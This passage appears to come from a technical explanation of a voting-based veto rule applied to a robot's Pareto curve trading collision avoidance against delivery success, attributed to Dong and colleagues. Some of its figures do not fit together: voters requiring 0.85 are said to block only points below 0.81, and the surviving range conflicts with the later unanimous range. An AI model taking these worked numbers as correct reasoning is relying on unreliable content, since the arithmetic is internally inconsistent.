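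To apply this to the robot's Pareto curve, suppose 30 of 100 voters care only about collisions and approve of strategies that avoid them with probability at least 0.85. The other 70 care only about deliveries and approve of strategies that reach the depot with probability at least 0.80. The 30 voters can block the 30% of the curve that is worst for them, where the probability of avoiding collisions is below 0.81. The 70 voters could block more, but they disapprove only of points where the probability of reaching the depot is below 0.80. The points from (0.81, 0.89) to (0.90, 0.80) remain.

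Everyone approves of the points from (0.85, 0.85) to (0.90, 0.80). Dong and colleagues hold that an option some voters disapprove of should not pass when another option has unanimous approval, so only this range is left. Of the two earlier rules, maximising the smaller probability chooses the first endpoint and Nash bargaining chooses the second. The method doesn't choose between them, since it is meant to exclude unacceptable options and leave the final decision for later.
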